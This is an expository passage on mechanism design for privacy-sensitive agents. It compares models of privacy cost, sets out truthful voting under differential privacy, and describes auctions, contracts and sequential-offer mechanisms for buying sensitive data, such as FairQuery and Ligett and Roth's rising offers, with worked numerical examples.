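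In the first version of his paper, he measured the cost as v times the mutual information between an agent's type and the mechanism's outcome, given her strategy. Under this measure, a strategy that ignores her type has zero cost. The later version replaces the formula with general conditions, including that such strategies must have zero cost.

The sandwich puzzle from the first section began as an objection to the mutual information formula. In Nissim and colleagues' original version, Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he wants rye or wholewheat. Each preference is equally likely, and Bob doesn't want her to know his. If he answers honestly, the mutual information between his preference and his sandwich is one bit, the maximum. If he tosses a coin, it is zero, but he gets the wrong bread half the time. So if avoiding one bit of disclosure matters more to Bob than half the value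 of getting the right bread, the formula implies that he should toss the coin.

Alice hears "rye" half the time whether Bob answers honestly or tosses a coin, so she can't tell which he is doing. An honest answer tells her nothing if she believes he is tossing a coin. If she believes he is honest, she will still draw conclusions when he tosses a coin, although they will often be wrong.

Nissim and colleagues think the coin toss is useful because it protects Bob even if Alice knows his strategy, which honest reporting does not. They object that the formula calculates Bob's privacy loss from his actual strategy, as if Alice always knew it. Xiao's thought experiment is right that the same report can reveal more or less, but how much it reveals depends on what the observer believes about the strategy.

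Chen and colleagues raise two other objections to mutual information. It counts all bits equally, but most people would mind revealing the first digit of their salary more than the last. It also averages over all the types an agent might have had, even though she knows her own type when she decides.

### An upper limit instead of an exact cost

Nissim and colleagues respond by assuming only that the privacy cost is at most v·ε. The linear cost meets this condition. So does v times the mutual information between one agent's type and the output of an ε-differentially private mechanism, because that mutual information is at most ε. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) uses the same condition for most of its results and calls it the most general assumption in the literature.

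The weaker assumption makes the designer's task harder. Ghosh and Roth's proofs rely on the cost being exactly v·ε, so a designer can deter misreporting with the prospect of a larger privacy cost. If the cost may be zero, the designer can't rely on this deterrent. Honesty has to be the best choice for every cost between zero and v·ε, so the agent must gain something from telling the truth besides a lower privacy cost.

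In one of Nissim and colleagues' examples, a publisher wants to know which of its magazines is most popular, so it asks readers to name their favourite and sends each a free copy of the one they name. Encryption hides which magazine each reader receives, so only the winner's name is disclosed, and the publisher chooses the winner with some randomness. If a reader values her favourite magazine at least g more than any other, lying loses her at least g in magazine value and spares her at most v·ε in harm from lost privacy. She therefore answers honestly whenever ε is below g/v.

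For example, if g is $2 and v is $16, any ε below 0.125 is enough. With three magazines and ε = 0.1, the chance that the announced winner trails the true favourite by more than 100 votes is at most 1.3%. No ε works for everyone if v can be arbitrarily large, so the publisher sets a threshold for v and ignores the votes of readers who report a higher value. As the number of readers grows, the publisher can raise the threshold and lower ε, and the share of readers above the threshold shrinks.

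A designer can create a reward for truthful reporting where none exists. Nissim and Xiao describe a seller of a digital good who asks buyers what it is worth to them, in whole cents up to $1, and sets a single price. Anyone who reported at least that price has to buy, and nobody else can. The seller usually chooses a price that brings in close to the maximum revenue, but sometimes picks one at random. Because the price is sometimes random, a buyer who lies risks paying more than the good is worth to her or missing a bargain.

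This incentive is very weak. When the price is random, a lie costs the buyer at least 0.005 cents on average. Suppose v is $1 and the seller picks a random price 10% of the time. Nissim and Xiao's condition then requires ε to be below about 1.7 millionths. With so much noise, their accuracy guarantee allows the seller to fall millions of dollars short of the best revenue, so the guarantee is useful only with many millions of buyers.

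### A cost that depends on the outcome

Chen and colleagues take a different approach and let the cost vary with the result that actually occurs. They hold the other agents' reports fixed and ask how much the probability of this result could have depended on hers. The privacy cost of an outcome o then satisfies

privacy cost of o ≤ F( max P(o | she reports s) ÷ P(o | she reports t) )

where the maximum is over all pairs of reports s and t. F is a function that can differ between people. It tends to zero as the ratio tends to 1, so an outcome that was about equally likely whatever she reported costs her almost nothing. Pai and Roth use the natural logarithm for F. Differential privacy limits the same ratio for every outcome at once, so with this choice the cost is never more than ε. For an agent who minds more or less than this, Nissim and Xiao multiply the logarithm by a personal value, which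 is v in the notation used here.

The formula leaves out the agent's own strategy, so it gives the same result for an honest Bob and a Bob who tosses a coin. But it doesn't help predict which sandwich Bob will choose, because Alice always hands over the bread he names, which makes one of the probabilities zero and the ratio infinite. The model is useful only for mechanisms with some randomness.

### When honesty is worth the cost

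Chen and colleagues apply this model to an election between two candidates, A and B. A trusted party counts the votes and works out A's lead, which is negative if B is ahead. It then draws a random whole number k, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|/2), and declares A the winner if the lead is at least k. (Their paper has ε in place of ε/2. But a voter who switches sides changes the lead by two, so ε/2 is needed for ε-differential privacy.)

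A voter's stake is how much more she values a win by her own candidate than a win by the other. With the logarithmic cost and v = 1, an honest vote is best for her if her stake is greater than 2ε. The proof compares an honest vote with a vote for the other candidate, with the other votes and the random number held fixed.

- If both votes lead to the same winner, she gets the same value from the outcome. Her privacy cost is also the same, because it depends on the winner, the rules and the other votes, but not on her own vote. She gains nothing by lying.
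- If the two votes lead to different winners, her candidate wins when she is honest and loses when she lies. Lying therefore costs her the whole stake. The privacy term lies between −ε and ε for each winner, so lying can improve it by at most 2ε.

Since this holds for every value of the random number, she would vote honestly even if she knew it in advance, provided nobody else did. The factor of two comes from allowing the privacy term to be a benefit as well as a loss. Nissim and Xiao use much the same argument, but they count only a loss of at most v·ε from disclosure, so they require a stake greater than v·ε, which is enough if disclosure can only hurt the voter. The same reasoning shows that she should not abstain, because abstaining can only change the result in favour of the candidate she likes less.

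Suppose her stake is $50 and v is $200. With ε = 0.1, the privacy cost of either result is at most $20, so lying saves her at most $40, less than her stake, and honesty is best. Any ε below 0.125 would work, however many people vote. The drawback is that the less popular candidate sometimes wins. With ε = 0.1, a candidate who is 100 votes behind wins about 0.3% of the time. On average, the number of voters who get their preferred candidate is at most about four below the maximum, whether a thousand people vote or a million.

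The argument holds only if voters care about the result. A voter who is indifferent between the candidates might vote for the one whose victory would reveal less about her.

It also works in a lopsided race, even though a single vote then hardly matters. If the woman's candidate leads by 100 votes, including hers, switching her vote cuts the lead to 98 and has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of changing the winner. Honesty is then worth only 1.7 cents to her on average. But lying can reduce her privacy cost only when it changes the winner, so it saves her at most $40 divided by 2,900, or 1.4 cents, on average. As her influence shrinks, the benefit of honesty and the most she could save by lying shrink in the same proportion.

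The other models give very different costs for the same honest vote. In the table, v is $200 per unit of ε or per nat, and the mutual information is calculated assuming she was equally likely to prefer A or B.

| Cost model | Cost of an honest vote in the lopsided race |
|---|---|
| Proportional to ε | $20 |
| Mutual information | Less than 0.1 cents |
| Upper limit of v·ε | Anything from nothing to $20 |
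| Depends on the outcome | At most 7 cents if the leader wins, at most $20 if the leader loses |

If a designer knows only that the voter's privacy loss is at most v·ε, they can't rule out that a lie would reduce that loss by much more than the 1.7 cents she gains from honesty. Nissim and colleagues therefore need a direct reward for telling the truth, such as the free magazine, while Chen and colleagues can rely on the election result alone.

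### The adversary's beliefs

Chen and colleagues justify their model by treating privacy as a concern about what other people believe. Their adversary starts with a prior about an agent's type and a belief about her strategy. He knows everyone else's reports, sees the outcome and applies Bayes' rule. If x is the ratio in their formula, his posterior probability for each of her possible types is between 1/x and x times the prior. In the lopsided race, a win for the leader gives an x of about 1.0003, so an adversary who thought the woman equally likely to prefer either candidate would change his estimate by less than 0.02 percentage points. If her wellbeing depends smoothly on what he believes, this change has a very small effect on it, and that effect is her privacy loss.

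On this reading, the agent's actual strategy is not part of the formula because only the strategy the adversary believes she is using affects his conclusions. If the rules make honesty her best choice, he will naturally assume that she is honest. His assumption and her behaviour then support each other, as in an equilibrium. The adversary in this model only updates his beliefs. In other models he also acts on them, and the privacy cost is the harm his response does to the agent.

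Chen and colleagues concede several limits, including that a small change in belief can cause a large harm. For example, an employer who ranks applicants may reject a woman because she has dropped one place. Chen and colleagues reply that she usually doesn't know the cut-off, so from her point of view a small change in the employer's belief only slightly changes her chance of rejection. Nissim and Xiao note that a cost limit of v·ε covers such harms without relying on this argument. Differential privacy limits the change in the probability of every later event, including a rejection, however abruptly the employer's decision depends on his beliefs.

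Another limit is that the formula measures only what an agent's own report reveals beyond what everyone else's reports reveal. In the precinct where all the voters share a preference, the noise rarely changes the result of their unanimous vote, so the winner's name still reveals their preference. Yet each voter's privacy loss in the model is close to zero, because the result would almost certainly have been the same without her vote.

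People may care about how they see themselves, not only about what others believe. Reporting a certain type can affect a person's self-image, and a voter might feel this even if nobody else learned anything from her ballot.

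## Why asking people to price their data reveals the data

Voters who care about the winner have a reason to vote honestly, but a patient usually has no stake in what an analyst learns from her medical record, so the analyst has to pay her to use it. The right amount differs from patient to patient, and only the patient knows her own. If the analyst asks her to name the amount, her answer can reveal what is in the record.

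### The sensitive surveyor's problem

In what Pai and Roth call the sensitive surveyor's problem, an analyst wants to estimate accurately what share of a population has some sensitive property, while spending as little money as possible. People bear a cost when the analyst uses their data, and they will misstate this cost if they gain by doing so.

Offering everyone the same price gives a biased estimate if people with the property want more money than people without it. Suppose the 1,000 people in the survey example would accept the following payments for the use of their records.

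| Lowest acceptable payment | Ill | Not ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 40 | 640 | 5.9% |
| Over $50, up to $200 | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Over $200 | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If the researcher offers $50, only the people in the first row sell, and 5.9% of them are ill. If the offer is $200, the people in the second row sell too, but still only 11.6% of the sellers are ill, compared with the true figure of 20%.

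So she might ask everyone to name a price first. If people answer honestly and she knows how prices and illness are related, she should conclude that a woman who asks for $300 has a 71% chance of being ill. If the woman had instead refused the $50 offer, that chance would have risen only to 50%, because a refusal shows only that her price is above $50. Pai and Roth imagine a survey of AIDS prevalence in which the stated prices fall into a low cluster and a high cluster. The analyst could then learn something about prevalence before buying any data.

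People who foresee this have a reason to misstate their prices. An ill woman who wants at least $300 can cut the researcher's estimate of the probability that she is ill from 71% to 33% by asking for $100, or to 5.9% by asking for $40. But the researcher may accept her offer, and she would then sell for less than her cost. If many ill people understate their prices, the table no longer describes the prices people report, and any estimate that relies on it will be wrong.

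Ghosh and Roth analyse two models. In both, people can misstate v, their cost per unit of ε, but not their health. In the insensitive value model, a person bears a cost only when the analyst uses her bit, and he can use her stated v however he likes. In the sensitive value model, v is as private as the bit, and she bears a cost when the analyst uses either one.

### An auction when the price is harmless

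Ghosh and Roth call an estimate of the number of ill people k-accurate if it misses by k or more at most a third of the time. They show that for a population of n and any α between 0 and 1, an αn/4-accurate estimate requires a privacy loss ε of at least 1/(αn) from at least (1 − α)n people. For example, a 25-accurate estimate for a population of 1,000 requires an ε of at least 0.01 from at least 900 people.

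To see why, suppose that more than 100 people had an ε below 0.01. At least 50 of them would have the same health status. Switching the status of those 50 would change the true count by 50, but it would change the probability of any range of estimates by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The estimate would therefore still fall within 25 of the old count more than 40% of the time, which is too often for an accurate estimate of the new count. Random sampling doesn't avoid this requirement, because everyone who might be sampled has a nonzero ε.

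The analyst's task is therefore to buy a small, equal amount of privacy from nearly everyone. For an analyst with a fixed budget B, Ghosh and Roth design an auction called FairQuery:

1. Each person states her v, and the auction sorts the figures from lowest to highest.
2. The auction finds the largest k for which v_k ÷ (n − k) ≤ B ÷ k. This means that the k people with the lowest figures would all accept an equal share of the budget for an ε of 1/(n − k).
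3. It adds up the bits of these k people and adds (n − k)/2 to stand in for everyone else. It then adds random noise with a typical size of n − k and publishes the result.
4. It pays each of the k people B/k or v_{k+1} ÷ (n − k), whichever is smaller. The others receive nothing.

Suppose 1,000 people have values of v from $1 to $1,000, in steps of $1, and the budget is $8,100. The auction buys an ε of 0.01 from the 900 people with the lowest values and pays them $9 each. The stand-in for the other 100 people is wrong by at most 50, whatever their health. The noise is below 110 two thirds of the time, so the estimate is accurate to within about 160. No other use of the same purchases could guarantee an error below 25. With a budget of $48,020, the auction would buy an ε of 0.05 from 980 people at $49 each, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 32.

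Honesty is best because a person's stated v determines whether she sells, but not how much she is paid if she does. A woman whose v is $950 could sell by claiming $100, but she would receive $9 for a sale that costs her $9.50. Someone whose v is $500 earns a $4 profit by being honest and would lose it by claiming $950.

Ghosh and Roth prove that no truthful, individually rational mechanism that buys the same ε from every seller at a single price gets a more accurate estimate from the same budget. A second auction reaches a fixed accuracy target at the lowest cost of any mechanism in this class. The analyst still pays extra because he doesn't know people's costs. If he had known every v in the example, he could have paid each seller exactly her cost, about $4,050 in total instead of $8,100.

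### When the price is as sensitive as the data

The auction's cut-off, amount of noise and total payment all depend on the stated figures. In the sensitive value model, differential privacy has to protect each person's v as well as her bit. This protection has to cover both the estimate and the total payment, because the analyst sees both. He does not see the individual payments.

Ghosh and Roth prove that if v can be arbitrarily large, no individually rational direct revelation mechanism can meet this condition and also be k-accurate for any k below n/2. An accuracy of n/2 is worthless, because an analyst who always answers "half" never misses by more than that and needs no data at all. The proof has three steps:

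1. Accuracy uses up a minimum amount of privacy. For any set of records, the estimate falls in either the lower or the upper half of the range at least half of the time. Suppose it is the lower half. If everyone were ill instead, an accurate estimate would fall in the upper half at least two thirds of the time. Changing one person's record can raise the probability of an upper-half estimate by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is that person's privacy parameter. To get from one half to two thirds, the parameters of all n people must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.
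2. Individual rationality turns this into money. Each person must receive at least v·ε. If everyone's v is $1 million, the total payment is therefore always at least about $288,000.
3. Differential privacy extends this minimum to every other case. If a total below $288,000 has probability zero for one set of inputs, it has probability zero for all of them, because multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. The mechanism must therefore pay at least $288,000 even when everyone's v is $1. The same argument works for any larger v, so no finite payment is enough.

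A mechanism that hides people's prices perfectly has to pay as if every price might be enormous. The analyst could set a limit on v, but people with higher values would then not take part, and Ghosh and Roth point out that this brings back the bias the auction was meant to remove.

### A stronger version of the theorem

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2018), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, find two gaps in this result. The third step fails under a common, weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a tiny extra probability on top of the factor e^ε. The proof also assumes that the analyst sees the total payment. If observers can't see what a person receives, a simple mechanism is individually rational and accurate. Each person reports her v and receives v·ε, and the mechanism publishes the count with noise. However, everyone gains by overstating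 v.

Nissim and colleagues close both gaps by also requiring truthfulness, but only for people whose v is zero. They assume that privacy losses are never negative and that people with a v of zero lose the same whatever v they report. They also assume that when changing a person's data could shift the probability of some set of published estimates by at least δ, where δ is no more than 1/(6n), her loss can exceed any given amount if her v is high enough. Under these conditions, an individually rational mechanism with finite payments cannot reliably tell a population in which everyone is ill from one in which nobody is. This holds even if nobody in either population cares about privacy.

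The proof starts with 1,000 people who are all healthy and have a v of zero. One woman first becomes ill with an enormous v, and then her v returns to zero while she stays ill. After the first change, the mechanism can't pay her more than it would pay an ill woman with a v of zero, who would otherwise claim the enormous v. This limits her payment, which must cover her loss, so her data can have almost no effect on the estimate. Each of the two changes therefore shifts the probabilities by less than 1/6,000. Making both changes for all 1,000 people shifts them by less than one third in total, but an estimate that is right two thirds of the time about both the healthy and the ill population needs a shift of at least one third.

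The theorem depends on people minding very small effects. An analyst could question 1,000 random people out of a million and publish the share who are ill. Each person's health would then have at most a one in a thousand chance of affecting the result. If this kept everyone's loss below some fixed sum, however high their v, the analyst could pay everyone that sum and get an accurate estimate.

### Monotonic valuations

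Another way around the theorem is to assume that people mind fewer kinds of disclosure. Nissim and colleagues note that one value of a private bit is often more sensitive than the other, as with HIV status, and that people with the sensitive value will probably value privacy more. They call valuations monotonic if a person's loss depends only on how well the result distinguishes her from certain types with the opposite bit. An ill woman is compared with healthy people whose v is the same as hers or lower, and a healthy woman with ill people whose v is the same or higher. Under this definition, people mind revealing their v only where it is evidence about the bit. This assumption would be wrong if a price were embarrassing in itself, for example because a low one suggested that the seller was desperate for money.

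The mechanism sets a budget B and a privacy parameter ε in advance. Suppose B is $10,000, ε is 0.1 and the number of people, n, is 1,000. Anyone who states a v of up to B/(2εn), which is $50, receives $10, and the mechanism uses her bit. If someone states a higher v, the mechanism pays her nothing and counts her as healthy, whatever her record contains. It then publishes the number of people counted as ill, with noise added.

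The mechanism is individually rational for everyone, including an ill woman with a v of $200. It counts her as healthy, as it would if she were healthy and had a v of $200 or less. The published total therefore reveals nothing she minds, and she needs no payment. This protects her only from outsiders who can't see her payment. The operator sees her stated v, which is evidence of her illness.

The mechanism is truthful only for people whose v is at most $50. Their privacy loss or benefit is at most $5, so lying can improve it by at most $10, and any lie that has an effect forfeits the $10 payment. Unlike FairQuery, the mechanism stays truthful for these people even if v·ε is only an upper limit on their loss. An ill woman with a v of $200 might report a v of $50 to collect the payment, but this does no harm because the mechanism then counts her correctly.

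The estimate can therefore be too low by the number of ill people with a high v, plus the noise. If there are 50 such people, the estimate has at least a 96% chance of falling between 90 below and 40 above the true count. But if most ill people have a v above $50, the mechanism may miss most of them.

Nissim and colleagues prove that raising the budget when many people state a high v cannot fix this in every case, even with monotonic valuations. Any mechanism that is individually rational, always makes finite payments and is truthful for people with a v of zero is inaccurate for some values of v. In the proof, the mechanism produces nearly the same estimates for a population of ill people who all value their privacy very highly as for a healthy population that doesn't care about it. The designer therefore needs a rough idea in advance of how many people have a high v.

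Nissim and colleagues also show that limiting payments limits accuracy. Suppose a mechanism pays at most $10 to anyone who states a v of zero, at most 50 people have a v above $50, and each person's loss is at least v times her effect on the probabilities. Then, for some such population, the estimate is more than 52 below or more than 2 above the true count at least 10% of the time. They note that this limit is loose, so a better mechanism than theirs may exist.

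### Why the revelation principle can fail

Economists often consider only direct revelation mechanisms, and they justify this with the revelation principle. As Haupt and Hitzig state it, if any mechanism produces a certain outcome in equilibrium, then so does a direct mechanism in which agents have no reason to misreport. The usual argument uses an imaginary computer that asks each agent for her type and then acts for her as that type would have acted in the original mechanism. If she is honest, she gets the original outcome. If she lies, the computer acts as another type would have, which she could have done herself in the original mechanism but chose not to.

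In the survey example, the researcher could replace her $50 offer with a computer that asks each person for her health and her lowest price, then accepts or refuses $50 for her. If everyone reports honestly, this direct mechanism leads to the same sales as the original. But if the researcher runs the computer, she learns that an ill woman who refuses is ill, whereas before she would have put the chance at 50%. The woman would do better to report that she is healthy and wants $300. The computer would still refuse for her, and the researcher would believe she was healthy, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

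The argument for the revelation principle breaks down here because it assumes that agents care only about the outcome. Pai and Roth therefore consider it unclear whether the principle holds for agents who value privacy. They suggest that designers might get better outcomes from the equilibrium of some other mechanism than from one in which honesty is always best. The principle would still hold in the survey if a party everyone trusted ran the computer and told the researcher only who accepted and who refused. Haupt and Hitzig add that the principle may also fail when the amount of information the designer may collect is limited.

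Ghosh and Roth first stated their impossibility theorem for every individually rational mechanism, but a later version of their paper covers only direct revelation mechanisms. Because the revelation principle does not apply here, the theorem does not rule out mechanisms in which the analyst makes offers instead of asking for prices.

*Privacy in Implementation* (Gradwohl, 2013) shows that the form of a mechanism matters even in a simple vote. Three people choose between A and B by majority, and the planner, who runs the vote, sees the ballots. Suppose all three prefer A, and each would rather mislead the planner than reveal her preference. If one of them votes for B, A still wins, and the planner wrongly concludes that she prefers B. She gains from the lie, so honest voting is not an equilibrium. In the election that Chen and colleagues analyse, honest voting works because a trusted party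 counts the ballots and publishes only the winner.

Gradwohl asks which decision rules a planner can carry out while learning nothing beyond the outcome. He requires every equilibrium to lead to the right outcome, which is more than the revelation principle guarantees even in ordinary settings. If there are two options, any two people might disagree about them, and everyone acts once, at the same time, the only rules that work are to ignore everybody or to let one person decide.

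Majority rule becomes possible if the mechanism has stages. In the first stage, people try to agree on the outcome, and if they all name the same one, the planner adopts it and learns nothing more. If they don't, a second stage makes everyone reveal her preferences. In equilibrium the second stage never happens, but the threat of it prevents people from agreeing on the wrong outcome. If they did, someone would gain by breaking the agreement, even though everyone would then have to reveal her preferences.

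This requires at least three people who know one another's preferences and care about privacy only when the outcome is the same either way. Gradwohl concedes that his general construction also relies on games in which people compete by naming integers, which are unrealistic.

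## What accepting or refusing an offer reveals

An analyst who wants to get around Ghosh and Roth's impossibility theorem can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a fixed payment for the use of a person's data that she can only accept or refuse. Her answer reveals less than stating her own price would, but it can still reveal a lot, as the refused survey showed.

Fleischer and Lyu choose the payments so that accepting or refusing an offer reveals nothing about a person's private data. Ligett and Roth let the surveyor learn from the answer, but limit what everyone else can learn from it.

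### An offer that both groups accept equally often

Suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 are ill, and a researcher wants to publish an estimate of that number with a privacy parameter ε of 0.1. Each person's privacy cost is εv, where v varies from person to person. Among people without the illness, v is spread evenly between $0 and $100, so their costs run up to $10. Among ill people, v is spread evenly between $0 and $400, so their costs run up to $40.

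If people accept any payment that covers their cost, 80% of people without the illness and 20% of people with it accept a single offer of $8. These are the same acceptance rates as in the refused survey, so a refusal again raises the probability of illness from 20% to 50%. Only 5.9% of the sellers are ill, so they are a poor sample of the population.

If the researcher raises the offer to $32, all of the healthy people and 80% of the ill people accept. The sample improves, since 16.7% of the sellers are now ill. But only ill people still refuse, so refusing proves that a person is ill.

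Fleischer and Lyu avoid this with a contract that promises a different payment for each type:

1. The researcher chooses an acceptance probability q, here 0.8.
2. For each type, she finds the value of v that a share q of that type does not exceed. Here it is $80 for people without the illness and $320 for ill people.
3. She offers everyone the same contract, which pays ε times the value for the seller's type. A seller receives $32 if her record shows the illness and $8 if it doesn't.

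| Offer | Acceptance, not ill | Acceptance, ill | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 for everyone | 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 50% |
| $32 for everyone | 100% | 80% | 16.7% | 100% |
| $8 if not ill, $32 if ill | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Neither answer to the third offer changes the researcher's belief, so refusing costs nothing and each person only has to compare the payment with her cost of accepting. An ill woman whose v is $300 has a cost of $30, so she accepts and gains $2, while one whose v is $350 has a cost of $35 and refuses.

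Fleischer and Lyu call a mechanism perfectly data private if it pays a person at least εv on average whenever the researcher's belief about that person's data changes. Their contract meets this condition because the researcher reads only the records of people she pays. A single offer of $8 does not, because the researcher learns something about people who refuse it but pays them nothing. A direct mechanism that collected everyone's v and then applied the contract would fail for the same reason.

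### From the sellers to an estimate

The sellers are a representative sample, so the researcher can count the ill people among them and divide by q. On average she counts 160, which gives the correct total of 200. Before dividing, she adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or 10, so that the published number is differentially private. Fleischer and Lyu show that, at least two thirds of the time, the error is below

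√( 3 × [ n₁(1 − q)/q + 2/(εq)² ] )

where n₁ is the number of ill people. The first term in the brackets reflects chance in who happens to accept, and the second reflects the added noise. In this example the limit is 33.

The researcher expects to pay $10,240, half of it to the 160 ill sellers. She could save money by choosing a lower q, such as 0.5. The payments would then be $5 and $20 and the expected bill $4,000, but the limit on the error would rise to 55. Fleischer and Lyu compare their mechanism's bill with the lowest possible for a truthful mechanism that had access to every record beforehand, had no privacy requirement and bought an unbiased sample. They prove that their mechanism's bill is close to this benchmark when costs are never negative.

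### What the researcher has to know

The researcher needs to know how v is distributed within each group, though not how many people are ill. Nissim and colleagues point out that the results no longer hold if she is wrong about this distribution. Suppose v actually ranges up to $800 among ill people. Then only 40% of them accept $32, and the researcher's estimate averages 100 instead of 200. Refusals also become informative again. An observer who knows the true distribution should put the chance that a person who refused is ill at 43%.

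It is not obvious where she would get this knowledge. She might have figures from an earlier study, but asking a sample of ill people for their prices would bring back the problem from the previous section.

When people's costs take only a few values, a fixed payment may not attract the intended share of them. Suppose that half of the ill people have a cost of $20 and the other half a cost of $40. A payment of $20 attracts 50% of them and a payment of $40 attracts all of them, so no fixed payment attracts 80%. Fleischer and Lyu solve this by drawing the payment for ill people at random for each person. In this example, the payment is $40 with probability 0.6 and $20 otherwise, so 80% of ill people accept overall.

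However, this hides a person's health only from someone who doesn't know which version she received. Anyone who refuses the $40 version must be healthy, because every ill person would have accepted it. Someone who refuses the $20 version has a 38% chance of being ill. Another party would therefore have to draw the payments and keep the draws secret from the researcher.

The design also needs a bit that the researcher can verify, such as an entry in a medical database that she may read with the person's permission. If she had to rely on what people told her, a healthy person could earn an extra $24 by claiming to be ill. *Buying Private Data without Verification* deals with surveys whose answers nobody can check.

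### When the payment reveals the illness

The contract hides a person's health when she refuses, but when she accepts, anyone who sees how much she was paid can tell whether she is ill. A $32 payment from the researcher on her bank statement means she is ill, and an $8 payment means she isn't.

Fleischer and Lyu therefore add random noise to each payment. To hide the $24 gap between the two sums with ε = 0.1, the noise has a typical size of $24 ÷ 0.1, or $240. Seeing a payment can then change an observer's odds that the seller is ill by at most about 10.5%. But the noise is many times larger than the payments, so about 48% of healthy sellers and 44% of ill sellers would draw a negative payment and owe the researcher money. Her total bill would still average $10,240, with a standard deviation of about $9,600.

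Each seller still gains on average, so the mechanism is individually rational in the weaker sense that Fleischer and Lyu use. But few people would sign such a contract, and a researcher who wanted to use it would probably have to keep the exact payments secret.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the offer

If the researcher cared only about accuracy, she would not need equal acceptance rates. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (2017) proposes a menu of prices, each paired with a probability that the researcher buys at that price. Someone whose cost is c gains (P − c) × A on average by choosing price P and probability A. The researcher then gives each purchased record a weight of 1/A, so a record she had a one in five chance of buying counts five times. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, gives an unbiased estimate whatever the menu.

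Suppose the researcher offers the same 1,000 people a choice between $20 with probability 0.8 and $50 with probability 0.2. People with a cost below $10 prefer the first option, and people with a higher cost prefer the second. All the healthy people and 50 of the ill people choose the first option, while the other 150 ill people choose the second. On average, she buys the records of 40 ill people from the first group and 30 from the second, so the weighted total is 40 × 1.25 + 30 × 5 = 200.

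The estimate is correct on average, but everyone who chose the second pair has revealed that she is ill, including the 120 people whose records the researcher didn't buy. In this model, people's gains depend only on the price, the probability and their cost, so nobody minds what the choice itself reveals.

### Rising offers to strangers

Ligett and Roth assume that the surveyor knows nothing about how people's costs relate to their health. She has to find a sufficient price by trial. Ligett and Roth first describe a simple version, in which she offers a random sample of people a low price and, if too few accept, doubles it and starts again with a new sample. Their full mechanism adds privacy protection and raises the price more gradually. It estimates the share of the population that is ill to within a chosen error α:

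1. In round j, the surveyor approaches 100(1 + ln j)/α² new people, chosen at random. She offers each of them (1 + η)^j dollars, where η is a small fixed number.
2. She counts the acceptances and adds random noise with a typical size of 1/α.
3. If the noisy count is at least a share 1 − α/8 of the people she approached in this round, she stops raising the price. Otherwise she begins the next round.
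4. She counts the ill people among those who accepted in the last round, adds new noise of the same size and divides by the number of people she approached in that round.

Ligett and Roth call the first three steps the Harassment Mechanism. Each person hears only one offer, so nobody gains by holding out for a higher price. Each answer affects only one count, so publishing all the noisy counts has a privacy parameter of α, the same as publishing one. The noise in step 4 also gives the final estimate a privacy parameter of α.

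This mechanism pays the same amount whatever a participant's health, so a healthy participant can't earn more by claiming to be ill. Ligett and Roth assume that the surveyor can verify the answers, for example with a blood sample. They add that a participant could gain very little by lying, because differential privacy limits how much one answer can affect any result.

### Which offers people accept

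In Ligett and Roth's two-stage cost model, ε₁ covers a person's decision and ε₂ covers her data. By their acceptance lemma, she accepts whenever the payment p is at least c(ε₁ + ε₂), where c is her cost function. Accepting such an offer leaves her with at least p − c(ε₁ + ε₂), which is zero or more, while refusing leaves her with zero at best, because she gets no payment and may still bear a cost.

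The lemma doesn't cover lower payments, and she may accept some of them. Suppose her decision reveals her health completely, and her cost is $10 at a parameter of 0.1 and $12 at 0.2. If both parameters are 0.1, refusing costs her $10 and accepting costs her $12. She should accept any payment above $2, but the lemma guarantees acceptance only at $12 or more.

Under what Ligett and Roth call one-sided truthfulness, people never turn down an offer that is sure to leave them no worse off, but they may accept one that leaves them worse off. Pai and Roth note that these departures from ordinary truthfulness only help the surveyor, because she wants as many acceptances as possible.

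### Why the estimate is accurate

Ligett and Roth prove that the estimate is within α of the true share more than two thirds of the time. There are three sources of error, and each stays within its limit except with a probability of at most 1/12:

- The people approached in the last round may differ from the population. Their share of ill people is within α/4 of the true share.
- Some people in the last round refuse, and the estimate treats them as healthy. The noise in the count could hide refusals by a further α/8 of the sample on top of the α/8 that the stopping rule allows. This lowers the estimate by at most α/4.
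- The noise in the final estimate changes it by at most α/4.

The total error is then at most 3α/4, and the chance that any of the limits fails is at most 1/4. The samples grow from round to round because the surveyor doesn't know how many rounds she will need. With fixed-size samples, a misleading round would become almost certain if the process went on long enough.

Suppose 20% of a large population is ill, the distributions of v are the same as before, α is 0.1, and η is 0.15. As in the previous model of the street-corner offer, accepting costs a person 0.1v more than refusing, so she accepts any payment of at least 0.1v.

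In the first round, the surveyor offers $1.15 to 10,000 people, and about 10% accept, which is below the 98.75% she needs to stop. By round 17 the offer is above $10, so only ill people refuse. In round 26 she offers $37.86 to about 42,600 people. About 98.9% accept, and she almost certainly stops there. The estimate should be close to 18.9%, slightly below the true 20%, because it treats the ill people who refused as healthy.

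The surveyor approaches about 870,000 people and pays about $9.4 million, but she uses only the records from the last round. If she had known the distributions, she could have started with the last offer and paid about $1.6 million. Ligett and Roth did not try to find the smallest samples that would work, so a version with smaller samples could cost much less.

### The limit on the cost

Ligett and Roth compare their mechanism with an imaginary surveyor who knows everyone's costs but must make everyone the same offer. Let v* be the value of v that all but a share α/8 of the population do not exceed, which is $375 in the example. For an error 32 times smaller than α, the imaginary surveyor would have to pay at least some amount B, which is proportional to v*/α. The expected cost of Ligett and Roth's mechanism is at most a constant times

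B × ln ln(αv*) + 1/α²

The double logarithm arises because the number of rounds needed to reach a sufficient price grows with the logarithm of that price, and the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The double logarithm makes little difference in practice. If v* in the example were a million times higher, ln ln(αv*) would rise only from 1.3 to 2.9.

The other rounds increase the cost by only a constant factor. The price rises by the same percentage each round, so all the rounds before the price is high enough together cost at most 1/η times as much as a full round at that price. After that, each round has at least a 3 in 20 chance of being the last. If η is below 3/17, the chance of continuing falls faster than the price rises, so the expected cost of the extra rounds is also bounded.

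The term 1/α² covers the case where the first offer is already higher than necessary. If everyone would accept one cent, the surveyor in the example would still pay $1.15 to each of 10,000 people.

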